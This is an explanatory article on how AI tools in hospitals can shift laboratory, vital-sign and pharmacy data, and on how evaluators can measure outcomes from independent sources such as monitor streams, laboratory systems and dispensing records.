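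Evaluators can now see more of the data behind a hospital's result. In August 2026, Quality Reporting Center (2026) announced corrected hospital reports for the readmission measure. The reports show whether CMS linked each patient's record to vital signs and laboratory results.

The tracing method works better on the mortality measure than on blood pressure control. Without the inputs an AI tool can write, the blood pressure measure has no diagnosis to identify its patients and may have no readings to score. An evaluator can remove the diagnosis codes from the mortality measure, refit the model, and still count deaths and adjust for patients' ages and first laboratory results.

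## Laboratory results: fixed values, influenced test ordering

Laboratory values are harder for an AI tool to change than diagnosis codes, but the tool can still influence which patients get tested, and that alone can change a hospital's figures.

### From the order to the record

A doctor orders a creatinine test in the EHR. In the US, the order must identify the patient, the person requesting the test and the test, according to CDC's *Addendum S*, a text of the federal laboratory rules. It doesn't have to state whether software suggested the test. A nurse draws the blood and sends the tube to the laboratory. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard* on test records requires the laboratory to record the specimen's identity, when it arrived and who tested it, and to keep any printout from the instrument. The analyser measures the creatinine and sends the number to the laboratory's computer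 system, which sends it to the EHR. Another section of the Code requires the laboratory to make sure the number arrives accurately. If the laboratory later finds a mistake, it must issue a corrected report and keep the original.

An ambient scribe has no part in any step after a test is ordered. It can misquote the creatinine in a visit note, but the value in the results field stays the same, and an auditor can compare that value with the laboratory's copy.

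This protection fails when AI copies results from outside documents. Suppose a patient brings a PDF of blood results from another hospital, and software reads it and fills in the results fields. If it reads 1.3 as 7.3, the EHR holds a false value that looks like any other laboratory result. *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a draft standard from the health data standards organization HL7, includes a fictional sample record that lists a large language model as the author of laboratory results and a PDF as the source. The sample doesn't show how often hospitals do this. The draft requires a label on every entry that AI has influenced but makes the detailed history optional, so HL7 warns that a missing history doesn't mean AI was uninvolved. An evaluator could keep only results that match an entry in the hospital's own laboratory system, but this would exclude tests that patients had elsewhere.

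The other exception occurs when a summary replaces the source. If a disease registry receives only the discharge summary, and an AI tool wrote "kidney function stable" in it, the registry holds the tool's description of the results instead of the laboratory's numbers, even though those numbers are still correct.

### The rate among patients who had the test

Suppose 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have acute kidney injury. Doctors test half of the patients, without regard to who is ill, and find 50 cases. The hospital then installs a tool that raises testing to 80%, and doctors find 80 cases. Recorded kidney injury rises by 60%, although the number of patients who have it is the same. If the hospital counts kidney injury as a complication of its care, the tool seems to have harmed 30 patients, when it may have helped them get treatment.

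Deriving the diagnosis from creatinine values instead of codes doesn't help here, because an untested patient has no value. Dividing the number of cases by the number of patients tested does help, since it gives 10% both times. But this works only because the doctors in this example chose which patients to test at random, and real doctors test the patients they are worried about.

Say they first tested the 500 who looked sickest and found 80 of the 100 cases. The tool then adds tests for 300 healthier patients, 10 of whom have kidney injury. Detected cases rise from 80 to 90, while the share of tests that are positive falls from 16% to about 11%. The hospital could report that kidney injury had become more common or less common, and either statement would accurately describe its data.

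Averages shift in the same way. Let Y be the result a patient would get if tested, and let R be 1 for patients who have the test and 0 for the rest. Then

average among those tested = average among everyone + Cov(Y, R) / P(R = 1).

P(R = 1) is the share of patients tested. The covariance, Cov(Y, R), is positive when patients with higher values are more likely to have the test, zero when testing is unrelated to the result, and negative when patients with lower values are more likely to have it.

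Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients with diabetes, whose HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over the previous few months, would average 7.5% if everyone had the test. Doctors test the 400 they are most concerned about, who average 8.4%. The other 600 would average 6.9%. After a tool prompts doctors to test 300 of those 600, the clinic's recorded average drops from 8.4% to about 7.8%. Nobody's blood sugar has changed, but the drop is large enough to look like a clinically important improvement.

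Test ordering has misled researchers. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a review of research on daily body rhythms, describes a 24-hour pattern in the glucose levels of critically ill patients that researchers first attributed to the body clock. According to the review, later work found that staff had tested sicker patients more intensively, which explained at least part of the pattern.

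### What the decision to test reveals

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how much information a test order carries apart from its result. They used the records of all 669,452 eligible patients seen at two Boston hospitals in a year to examine whether each of 272 laboratory tests helped predict three-year survival. After adjusting for age, sex and race, they found that having an order on record, without considering the result, was associated with survival for 233 of the tests.

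Patients who had a normal white blood cell count at 4 am had a three-year survival rate of 85.4%, compared with 93.0% for those who had an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% for those who had an abnormally high one at that time. Doctors rarely order blood tests in the middle of the night unless they are worried about a patient, and their worry was more informative about survival than the count itself. The interval between tests followed a similar pattern. Survival was 78.9% for patients with a normal count less than a day after their previous test, but above 95% for patients with an abnormal count at least a year after theirs.

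Agniel and colleagues then compared the value of each result with the timing of the test (the hour, the day of the week and the time since the last one) as predictors. For 174 tests, the value, the timing or both improved on a prediction from age, sex and race. Timing was the better predictor for 118 of them.

The researchers deliberately used simple models with one type of test at a time, so the finding doesn't mean that the time of a test should matter more to a doctor than its result. Some of the pattern also reflects where patients were, since early morning tests are much more likely than afternoon tests to be for inpatients, and some substances in the blood have a daily rhythm. The data are also two decades old. The main point for evaluators still holds. An order reflects a doctor's judgment, so a tool that changes the orders changes what they mean. If software starts prompting routine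 blood counts at 4 am, for example, a normal result at that hour will no longer be a bad sign.

The direction of the bias depends on the test. For 211 of the 233 tests, patients with an order were more likely to die than those without one. They were less likely to die for the other 22, which include cholesterol and prostate tests that doctors at these hospitals typically ordered at routine checkups. A prompt that extends blood gas testing to more patients will probably bring in healthier ones, while a prompt that extends cholesterol testing might bring in sicker ones and make the average result look worse.

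Selecting only patients who have enough data makes the problem harder to see. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anesthesia. Patients whom anesthesiologists had rated severely ill had laboratory results on about five times as many days as those rated healthy. An evaluator who requires, say, three results per patient therefore selects mostly sick people. If a tool prompts more tests, healthier people start to qualify, and the patients selected this year look healthier than last year's.

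### Sepsis warnings that come after suspicion

A prediction tool can also rely on the clinical judgment behind test orders. Yang and colleagues argue that developers then mistake the doctors' insight for the tool's performance. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2:00 and orders a blood culture, and at 2:05 the tool raises the patient's risk score because of the order. The usual checks for leaked data would find nothing wrong, because the tool hasn't used any information from the future. But its warning depends on a suspicion the doctor already had. A warning would be most valuable in a hospital where staff are slow to suspect sepsis, but there the tool won't have the order to use.

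Their 2026 preprint makes an argument about evaluation methods and doesn't report a new study of patients. It proposes choosing an observable sign of suspicion in advance, such as the first culture order, and scoring only predictions made before that sign appears. Evaluators should repeat the analysis with other signs, because some orders are routine and some suspicions are never recorded. Deleting test orders from the tool's inputs isn't enough, because a worried nurse also checks vital signs more often.

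Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) had already scored a tool this way in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They studied the first version of Epic's sepsis model on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020. They measured the chance that the model scored a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

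| Predictions counted | Score |
|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Before the first order for lactate or a blood culture | 0.49 |
| Before any sign of treatment or testing for sepsis | 0.47 |

In 85% of stays with sepsis, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. Lactate was the most common first order. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected that some of the model's data encoded doctors' suspicions, "perhaps unintentionally". According to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review, Epic replied that other organizations had used the same model with different workflows and published evidence of better patient outcomes. Both could be right, because a reminder may speed up treatment even when a doctor already suspects sepsis.

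The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 also doesn't isolate how much the model relied on doctors. An earlier cutoff leaves the model with less data of every kind, and Yang and colleagues caution that it also changes the mix of patients.

Epic's second version does much better. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 visits and stays at four health systems. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on predictions made before patients met the criteria, and between 0.80 and 0.90 on predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. Kamran's result therefore no longer reflects how well Epic's current model performs, although more than 100 organizations were still using the original in August 2025.

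The newer study has its own weakness, because staff received the model's alerts. An alert could prompt a doctor to order a culture, and the model would then be counted as ahead of the doctor. The alert could even help create the sepsis case, because the definition required a culture and antibiotics as well as signs of organ damage. Of two equally ill patients, only the one whose doctor ordered both would count. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels after the new model was introduced, which suggests that it didn't create many extra cases. But the hospitals had already been receiving alerts from the old model, so the earlier rates weren't free of influence either. Running the new model silently would have avoided both problems.

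Warning before the official onset of sepsis is also an easy standard to meet. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patient met the definition. A tool that warns five hours before onset could still be two hours later than a good doctor, though clinicians reading cases for a sepsis survey may suspect it sooner than they would on a busy ward.

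### Making test results comparable

The most direct remedy is to test patients on a fixed schedule. If every patient has a creatinine test on admission and on the third morning, and the evaluator ignores all other creatinine results, prompts from the tool can't affect who gets tested. The hospital pays for the extra tests, and patients give more blood. Patients who go home on day two have no second result, so a tool that speeds up discharge could still change the average.

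Results from before the tool could act are easier to use in an evaluation. The first blood test in the emergency department is good for judging how sick patients were on arrival, provided the tool doesn't also operate in triage. It can't show whether the tool helped, because it was taken before the tool acted. It may also miss illness that has already begun. For example, creatinine can take hours or days to rise after the kidneys start to fail.

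A hospital should at least publish the share of patients tested alongside the results. In the first kidney example, readers would see testing rise from 50% to 80% and know not to trust the increase in cases. They could also calculate how many patients might have kidney injury. With 500 of the 1,000 patients untested, the number could be anywhere from 50 to 550. With 200 untested, it could be anywhere from 80 to 280. Because these ranges overlap, the number of patients with kidney injury could have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

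Statisticians can narrow the range by weighting each result by the inverse of the patient's chance of being tested. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients look ill, and 80 of them have kidney injury, as do 20 of the other 800. Doctors test 80% of the first group, finding 64 cases, and 25% of the second, finding 5. The raw rate is 69 out of 360, or 19%. Counting each tested patient in the first group as 1.25 people and each in the second as 4 gives 80 + 20 = 100 cases among 1,000 patients, the true rate of 10%.

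The method depends on knowing why doctors ordered the test. *Feature importance analysis for patient management decisions* (2026) found that simple patterns often predict orders, such as recent results and the time since an earlier order. This is somewhat encouraging, because both are in the record. But a doctor may also order a test because a patient looks gray, and that reason may not be written down. The statistician could look for such details in the visit notes, but an AI scribe may have written those notes. Weighting also provides no information about a type of patient whom doctors never test. A tested patient who had a 2% chance of being tested counts as 50 people, so a few unusual results can swing the total. The statistician should estimate the chances separately for the periods before and after the tool's arrival, because the tool may have changed them. Even a randomized comparison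 needs this kind of correction if the tool affects testing.

Stored samples can show what a test would have found in patients whose doctors didn't order it. Mariathas, Allan and colleagues (2019), in *True 99th centile of high sensitivity cardiac troponin for hospital patients*, measured troponin, a marker of heart damage, in serum left over from 20,000 consecutive patients who had blood tests for any reason at a hospital in Southampton, England. They hid the results from doctors and patients unless a doctor had requested troponin. Of the 1,080 patients above the manufacturer's upper limit, 836 had neither a troponin request nor a diagnosis of a heart attack. A tool that prompted doctors to order troponin more widely could therefore add many cases of apparent heart damage to the records, even if patients' troponin levels had not changed.

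A hospital could do the same with creatinine before and after it installs an AI tool. The Southampton team needed special approval to test people without their consent and to withhold abnormal results, and both would be harder to justify for a condition that doctors could treat immediately. The method also covers only patients already having blood drawn, so if the tool prompts more blood tests of any kind, it changes which patients have leftover serum to study.

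## Monitor and device data compared with charted vital signs

A bedside monitor keeps measuring a patient's heart rate and oxygen level whether or not anyone writes the numbers down, whereas a blood test requires someone to draw blood. If the hospital stores the monitor's measurements, an evaluator can compare them with the vital signs that nurses and AI scribes enter in the chart.

### From the sensor to the chart

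A pulse oximeter shines light through a patient's finger, and the monitor estimates her blood oxygen from the light that gets through. The number on the screen is typically a moving average, as Goodwin, Eytan and colleagues explain in *Timing errors and temporal uncertainty in clinical databases* (2022). One Philips monitor they describe averages the heart rate over the last twelve intervals between beats. A gateway then sends the numbers over the hospital network to a server, and this can delay them by several seconds.

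Few monitor and device readings reach the chart. *Comparing Continuous with Periodic Vital Sign Scoring for Clinical Deterioration* (Peelen, Eddahchouri and colleagues, 2023) covers two Dutch wards where patients wore a device that sent their vital signs to a research database every minute. The EHR received a set only when a nurse validated it. The database collected about 10 million minutes of data, while the EHR received 38,547 sets, or roughly one set for every 260 minutes of device data.

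Other hospitals rely on staff to type in readings. At the four Oxford hospitals studied in Jackson, Woods and colleagues' *The quality of vital signs measurements and value preferences* (2023), staff scanned the patient's wristband and typed the readings into a tablet on the same stand as the measuring machine. Nothing checked that the typed numbers matched the machine's, or that anyone had taken a measurement.

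| Stage | What a person can do | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Attach it loosely or in the wrong place | Nothing |
| Monitor | Change its settings | Average, filter or fill in values |
| Gateway and server | Set a clock wrongly | Delay or lose readings |
| Choice of reading | Pick which minute to chart | Prompt an extra reading |
| Charted value | Round, estimate or mistype | Mishear a spoken number or put it in the wrong field |
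| Charted time | Enter the reading late | Attach the wrong time to a draft |

AI scribes mostly act on the last two rows. Microsoft's *Model and coach review of AI-generated output* tells nurses to correct the date and time before they start reviewing drafted values, because nurses can't change either one once editing begins. A nurse who skips that step may file a correct blood pressure under the wrong time.

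### Favored numbers and missed episodes

Charted vital signs were often inaccurate long before AI scribes. Jackson and colleagues examined nearly 4.4 million sets of readings from 135,173 patients and estimated that staff had wrongly recorded 11.3% of temperatures as exactly 36.0 °C. They suspect that in many of these cases staff hadn't used a thermometer. Rounding to the nearest ten affected only about 2% of blood pressures. The suspect 36.0 °C entries were more common when the patient's previous readings had been normal, so an AI tool that labels patients as low-risk could plausibly lead staff to guess more often.

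Charted breathing rates are especially unreliable because nurses often count breaths by eye. *Comparison of manual and automated respiratory rate measurements on hospital wards* (Gonem, Stones and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,121 nurse readings from 31 patients in Nottingham with readings from a wearable sensor taken within 15 minutes. Nurses recorded 20 breaths a minute in 22.7% of readings and 21 in only 3.4%. Counting for 15 seconds and multiplying by four would produce many 20s and no 21s. Nurses may also avoid recording 21 because it adds two points to the early warning score that British hospitals use, which may oblige them to call for help.

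Estimating a patient's respiratory rate instead of counting breaths can hide serious illness. In a small study of general practitioners, *The accuracy and feasibility of respiratory rate measurements*, doctors who counted breaths detected 86% of the patients who were breathing at least 22 times a minute, compared with 43% for doctors who estimated the rate.

Automated cuffs reduce rounding but don't eliminate it. *Association of an Automated Blood Pressure Measurement Quality Improvement Program* covers about 1.5 million systolic readings from 11 American clinics. Staff taking manual measurements had learned to record even numbers, so 20% of those readings should have ended in zero, but 32.8% did. With automated cuffs, 12.4% ended in zero, against an expected 10%. There were also too many readings of exactly 138, which is just below the limit of 140 in the quality measure for blood pressure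 control. Repeating high readings wouldn't favor 138 in particular, though it could produce more values in the 130s.

Charts also omit whole episodes. *Development and Comparative Performance of Physiologic Monitoring Strategies in the Emergency Department* (Kim and Jin, 2022) compared charted values with monitor recordings from 25,751 visits to Stanford's emergency department. The monitors showed that 1,417 patients developed low blood pressure. Nurses charted it for 364 of them (25.7%), a median of 15 minutes after it began. They charted only 13.3% of new cases of low oxygen.

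Those figures probably overstate how much nurses missed. Kim and Jin counted an episode if a single one-minute average crossed the threshold, and they set the threshold for low oxygen at a fairly mild 95%. The monitors took blood pressure with a cuff from time to time, and the researchers carried each reading forward until the next one, so some of the episodes may have come from a single bad reading.

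A charted value can differ from the monitor's without being wrong. Pham, Tachinardi and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Electronic Clinical Monitoring Systems in the Pediatric Intensive Care Unit*, made 110 bedside observations of 27 children on ventilators. Charted heart rates differed from the monitor's stored stream by a median of 11.4 beats a minute, and one differed by 87. Charted ventilator settings almost always matched what a researcher saw at the bedside. Settings stay the same for hours, while a child's heart rate can change within seconds, so some of the heart rate differences may be due to the values being recorded at different times.

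### Twelve minutes of low blood pressure

Suppose a monitor connected to a line in a patient's artery records low blood pressure from 2:10 to 2:22. The nurse charts one reading that hour, at 2:45, and it is normal. The monitor data show low pressure for 12 minutes, or 20% of the hour, while the chart shows no low pressure at all.

If such episodes start at random times, a nurse who charts every T minutes (T ≥ 12) will catch a 12-minute episode with probability 12/T, which is 20% for hourly charting and 40% for half-hourly charting. Suppose a ward has 100 of these episodes in a month and then installs an AI alert meant to prevent them. The table shows two possible results.

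| | Episodes on the monitor | Charting interval | Episodes in the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the alert | 100 | 60 minutes | 20 |
| Alert prevents 20; nurses chart more often | 80 | 30 minutes | 32 |
| Alert prevents none; nurses chart less often | 100 | 120 minutes | 10 |

In the second row, the alert works, but charted episodes rise by 60%. In the third row, the alert doesn't work, but charted episodes fall by half, perhaps because nurses trust it to warn them and take fewer readings.

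As with laboratory tests, using the share of low readings instead of the count doesn't reliably help. If the alert prompts one extra reading during each of the 100 episodes, the share could rise from 20 of 100 to 120 of 200 without any change in patients' blood pressure.

The timing of readings affects what they capture, so checking that their number stayed the same isn't enough. Kim and Jin simulated a schedule in which nurses chart every 80 minutes while a patient is stable and every 40 minutes after a vital sign changes. This schedule needed no more readings per visit than the nurses had taken, but captured 39% more of the episodes of low blood pressure.

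The remedy is to measure the outcome from the monitor in both groups, so that how often nurses chart cannot affect it. Khanna, O'Connell and colleagues (2026) did this in *Continuous vs Intermittent Postoperative Vital Sign Monitoring*, which analyzed 798 surgical patients on two wards in North Carolina. All the patients wore a device that recorded vital signs every 15 seconds. The wards took turns, about four weeks at a time, showing nurses the readings and sending them alerts. In the other periods, staff covered the screens and turned off all but the most extreme alarms.

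Patients whose nurses saw the readings spent a median of 71 minutes with oxygen below 90% over 48 hours, compared with 104 minutes for the others. Time with low blood pressure or a fast heart rate didn't clearly differ between the groups. Khanna and colleagues had also planned to compare what nurses did at the bedside, but the nurses had documented too little of it.

Even in this design, the alerts may change the measurement. A loose finger clip can give a falsely low oxygen reading. When the alarm sounds, a nurse reattaches the clip and the false reading ends, while in the other group it continues. Staff started oxygen therapy about equally often in the two groups (55% and 54% of patients), so reattached clips could explain part of the difference. Nurses could also have helped in other ways, such as waking drowsy patients or sitting them up. Blood samples taken at fixed times would help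 distinguish these explanations.

### When the monitor is wrong

A loose clip is one of many causes of false readings, or artefacts. *Vital Recorder*, a paper on a program for storing data from anesthesia equipment, lists interference from electrical surgical tools, patients moving, people leaning on the blood pressure cuff, and staff flushing an arterial line. A nurse interviewed for *Experiences of current vital signs monitoring practices and views of wearable monitoring* said that electrodes often fall off patients who are cold and sweaty. Artefacts may therefore be most common in the sickest patients.

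Researchers often remove artefacts by replacing each value with the median of surrounding values, but this can also remove real episodes. In the example above, a 5-minute median would keep all 12 minutes of low pressure, but a 25-minute median would erase them because normal readings would always outnumber low ones. The evaluator should therefore set the rule before seeing the results. *Continuous remote monitoring of postoperative vital signs with the Biobeat patch* gives explicit rules, such as rejecting an oxygen reading that differs from the previous one by eight points or more, and reports that four experts looked for artefacts the rules missed.

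Device records also have gaps. Peelen and colleagues obtained 79% of the minutes they expected, and at that rate a 48-hour recording would lack about ten hours. Some data went missing when patients left for tests or the device lost its connection. Staff also stopped monitoring some patients because of delirium or the start of palliative care, so the gaps weren't random. At Stanford, 45% of visits to monitored beds lacked at least one stored vital sign, and Kim and Jin had to exclude those visits.

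Clock errors can reverse the apparent order of events. Goodwin and colleagues cite a video camera and a record server whose clocks drifted apart by about half a second an hour. After a month without correction, two such clocks would differ by six minutes. An AI alert that came four minutes after a patient's blood pressure fell could then appear to have predicted the fall. Timestamps from a single device can also differ. *Analysing multi-perspective patient-related data during laparoscopic gynaecology procedures* reports that the two timestamps a Philips monitor sent with each message deviated from each other.

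Pulse oximeters also tend to read higher on darker skin. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, tested five fingertip models that England's health service had given patients to use at home. They compared 11,018 readings from 903 intensive care patients with oxygen levels in arterial blood. Readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with dark skin than for those with light skin. A difference of this size matters near a threshold. When the true level was 92% or lower, the oximeters showed more than 94% in 1% to 27% of readings on light skin and 8% to 62% on dark skin, depending on the model.

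The bias can change how many outcomes an evaluator counts. In one sleep study, oximeter-based scoring identified about 20% fewer breathing events in Black participants than in white ones (*Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients*, 2026). If an AI alert relies on the same oximeter the hospital uses to judge it, both will miss the same patients, and the alert will look more sensitive than it is. FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) proposes new testing recommendations, partly because of concerns about skin color, but it is still a draft, and finishing it is a second-tier priority for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, 2026).

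Device data are not automatically more accurate than a nurse's reading. Gonem and colleagues concluded that their wearable sensor needed more work before wide clinical use. Its breathing rates averaged 2.5 breaths a minute higher than the nurses' readings, and most individual readings were between 8 lower and 13 higher. The paper also cites a study in which breathing rates recorded by nurses predicted intensive care admission better than automated ones, possibly because nurses adjusted the number when a patient worried them. Another study found that automated rates were better at predicting death. The advantage of monitor data for evaluation is that a scribe or prompt can't alter a stored reading, though a prompt can still lead someone to move the sensor.

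### Monitors with their own AI

That advantage shrinks when the monitor contains AI. *FDA clears Masimo wearable monitor to detect opioid-related breathing risk* (Shryock, 2026) describes a hospital monitor that combines oximetry with AI pattern recognition to flag patients whose breathing is slowing. The trade magazine 24x7 reports on a new Medtronic oximeter that adapts its signal processing to the patient. Such processing may well make readings more accurate, but the device's software then helps determine the data.

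Suppose an update makes a monitor smooth out brief drops in oxygen readings. The monitor will then record fewer periods of low oxygen, and a hospital that judges the monitor's alerts by its own readings will credit the alerts for the decrease. Peelen and colleagues used a commercial risk score that similarly discounts extreme readings when the surrounding ones look normal. An evaluator should use the earliest signal the hospital can store, before the smoothing. If the manufacturer releases only processed numbers, the hospital could put another manufacturer's sensor on some patients and check whether both devices show the same improvement.

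### What to keep

An evaluator needs four things besides the chart:

- **The device's identity**, including its model, serial number and software version. Otherwise, a new oximeter could look like an effect of the AI tool.
- **The raw or least-processed stream**, with gaps left as gaps. If software fills a gap with the last reading, one low value can turn into an hour of low oxygen.
- **A clock record** that shows when staff or software synchronized each clock and how far off it was.
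- **The rule that links the stream to a patient.** A wristband scan is one such rule. If the hospital links data by bed instead, and staff enter a transfer half an hour late, the patient's record may include half an hour of someone else's heart rate.

The hospital should keep these in storage that reveals later changes, out of the tool vendor's control.

Hospitals can reasonably object to the cost. Goodwin and colleagues note that EHRs typically don't keep waveforms, the continuous traces behind the displayed numbers, because they are cumbersome. Their children's hospital in Toronto has stored more than four trillion measurements from over a million patient-hours, or about four million per patient-hour. Hospitals must also pay for staff time, because someone has to check the traces for artefacts that software misses.

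But most evaluations don't need every waveform. Recording four vital signs once a minute produces 240 values per patient-hour, about 17,000 times fewer than Toronto stores. A hospital could keep those values for every patient and, for a random sample of stays, also save the waveforms for people to check by eye. It should choose the sample at admission, because saving only the stays in which an alert fired would omit the episodes that the alert missed.

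Sampling limits how small a change the hospital can detect. About 5.5% of the Stanford patients developed low blood pressure, so 1,000 sampled visits would include around 55 cases. Comparing 1,000 visits from before an alert is introduced with 1,000 from after would probably reveal a drop of half, but a drop of a fifth could easily be chance.

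## Pharmacy dispensing and claims records

Patients take many of their medicines at home, where no bedside monitor can record whether they take them. But the pharmacy records what it dispensed and when, and an AI tool in the doctor's office can't edit that record.

### From the prescription to the claim

Suppose a doctor prescribes lisinopril, a daily blood pressure pill. The EHR sends the prescription to a pharmacy, and the pharmacist supplies 90 tablets. If the patient has drug insurance, the pharmacy typically sends a claim to a pharmacy benefit manager, a company that processes drug claims. *Data for drugs available through low-cost prescription drug programs* explains that the benefit manager returns a decision on the claim and later passes the data to the insurer. In Medicare's drug program, the insurer then sends a record of each fill to CMS.

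Fill records also go back to hospitals. *Linking Electronic Health Record Prescribing Data and Pharmacy Dispensing Records* (Wu, Hurst and colleagues, 2025) describes one route through Surescripts, a network that receives dispensing data from most major US pharmacies.

An AI scribe may draft a medication list for the visit note, along with a sentence such as "takes lisinopril daily". Scribes sometimes get the drug wrong. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that one turned pantoprazole, a stomach drug, into *plantenzorg*, the Dutch for "plant care". According to *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a newer scribe that used video as well as sound got only 46 of 2,160 data points wrong on simulated medication histories, including 16 drug names, strengths or forms.

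Even an accurate transcript can contain a false statement about adherence, because doctors often don't recognize which patients have stopped taking their pills. *Physician assessments of medication adherence and decisions to intensify medications* identified 211 patients whose refills left them without medication at least 20% of the time, and their clinicians recognized a significant problem in only 79 (37%).

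### Which parts of a claim are independent

A pharmacy claim records what the pharmacy supplied but often not why. Researchers usually get the reason from diagnosis codes on doctors' and hospitals' claims, so a combined claims dataset contains fields from very different sources.

| Field | Who supplies it | How an AI tool could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | Pharmacy, from the prescription | By changing what the doctor prescribes |
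| Quantity and days' supply | Pharmacy, from the prescription | By changing the amount prescribed |
| Fill date | Pharmacy | By prompting or automating a refill |
| Pharmacy | Pharmacy | By changing where the prescription goes |
| Diagnosis codes | Doctor or hospital | Direct write |

Claims data are therefore not independent as a whole. A single measure can mix these fields. In CMS's *2026 Star Ratings Technical Notes* (2025), the adherence score for common blood pressure drugs uses pharmacy fills but excludes patients with end-stage kidney disease, who are identified partly by diagnosis codes.

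An evaluator can also check diagnoses against treatment records. If a tool adds many diabetes diagnoses but few of those patients ever collect a diabetes drug, the diagnoses are worth reviewing. Some patients with mild diabetes don't need a drug, so a missing fill doesn't prove that a diagnosis is false. Transfusion claims can similarly help test anemia codes.

### Proportion of days covered

The standard measure of adherence from pharmacy data is

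proportion of days covered = days covered by dispensed supplies / days in the treatment period.

A patient who collects three 90-day supplies in a 365-day period has 270 of 365 days covered, or 74%. The usual threshold for adherence is 80%, or 292 days, so she counts as nonadherent even if her note records that she takes the drug every day.

In Medicare's version, the treatment period runs from the first fill of the year to December 31, or ends earlier if the patient dies or leaves the plan. The period must last at least 91 days, and the patient must have at least two fills. An insurer's score is the percentage of these patients who reach 80%. When someone refills the same drug early, the calculation moves the extra tablets to later days instead of counting a day twice.

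CMS also adjusts for hospital stays, because the hospital supplies the patient's drugs during that time. In one of its examples, a patient has tablets for 12 of 15 days, or 80%, and spends two of the covered days in the hospital. CMS removes those two days from the period and assumes she used the saved tablets later. She then has 12 covered days out of 13, or 92%.

The measure doesn't make a similar allowance when a doctor tells a patient to stop taking a drug. CMS confirmed this in a January 2025 email included in *Administrative Record* (2026), a court filing containing correspondence with the insurer Clover Health. An evaluator could exclude patients whose notes say the doctor stopped the drug, but an AI scribe may have drafted those notes, so the exclusion would give the tool a way to change the score. The evaluator should calculate the score both with and without those patients.

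Software can also raise the proportion by increasing the size of each supply. In *Change in Default Prescription Length and Statin Prescribing Behavior*, a health system changed the default prescription length in its EHR, and the share of statin (cholesterol drug) prescriptions written for 90 days rose from 70.7% to 91.7%. Suppose a patient starts a drug with 200 days left in the year, collects each supply on time and quits after 100 days. With 30-day supplies, she has collected four, covering 120 days, or 60% of the period. With 90-day supplies, she has collected two, covering 180 days, or 90%. She took the same number of tablets either way, but only the 90-day supplies put her above the threshold.

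Longer supplies may also help patients who would otherwise run out. An evaluator could separate the two effects by comparing patients whose supplies were the same length before and after the tool arrived.

### How medication lists compare

EHR medication lists often include drugs that patients no longer take. In a US trial, *Evaluation of a Web-Based Medication Reconciliation Application Within a Primary Care Setting*, pharmacists interviewed patients to check their lists. The most common discrepancy was a listed drug that the patient reported not taking. Patients under usual care had a median of two such discrepancies.

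Pharmacy lists have errors too. *Discrepancies in prescribed medications*, a study of older patients on several drugs, found that patients' accounts disagreed with their general practitioner's list for 23% of medicines and with their pharmacy's list for 20%. *Discrepancies in patients' medication lists from pharmacies in Sweden* found that 66% of patients had at least one discrepancy among the prescriptions on their pharmacy list, and explains that a doctor could change a dose in the EHR without sending the change to the national prescription register. Evaluators should therefore use dated dispensing records rather than a pharmacy's list of current prescriptions.

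Which drugs appear in the records depends on the source. Liu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Medication data harmonization and utilization patterns during pregnancy*, compared a national database of US insurance claims with the EHR of Ohio State University's medical center. The two shared only two of their ten most common drugs. The most common drug was the antibiotic amoxicillin in the claims and oxytocin, which hospitals give during labor, in the EHR. Acetaminophen appeared for 298 of every 1,000 patients in the EHR but 73 of every 1,000 in the claims. These differences fit the researchers' warning that claims can miss drugs given in the hospital, but they aren't error rates, because the databases cover different patients.

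### Prescriptions that patients never collect

Some patients never start a drug that their record lists them as taking. *Non-dispensed prescriptions* (Kari, Nurminen and colleagues, 2024) examined 26 million prescriptions written in Finland in 2020 and found that patients never filled 13.3% of them during the two years they were valid. *Primary Non-Adherence and Associated Factors in Patients with Atrial Fibrillation in Germany* found that patients never filled 10.6% of 57,290 first prescriptions for blood thinners.

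Two American studies report higher figures. At Duke University's health system, 22.2% of 1,254 children with a new prescription for a psychiatric drug had no recorded fill within 30 days. Michaels and Pourian (2026), in *Linking Dispense Data to Electronic Health Orders*, found no fill within 14 days for 23.1% of 3,404 antibiotic orders for children's ear infections at the University of California, San Francisco.

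Michaels and Pourian think most of those UCSF orders truly went unfilled, because 98.3% of the pharmacies had sent the EHR at least one fill record during the study. But a pharmacy could send one record and omit many others. They also suspect that records went missing at UCSF's own pharmacies, which were changing operators. Only 67.5% of orders sent there had a recorded fill, compared with 82.4% at Walgreens. If UCSF's pharmacies had matched Walgreens, about 19% of orders overall would have had no recorded fill.

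An evaluator who judges a tool by the prescriptions doctors write can overestimate how many patients start treatment, because some do not collect their drugs. *Medication nonadherence* cites a review of 33 studies in which 25% of patients with high blood lipids did not collect a new prescription. At that rate, if a tool prompts doctors to prescribe a new cholesterol drug to 100 patients, at most 75 would start taking it.

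### What pharmacy records miss

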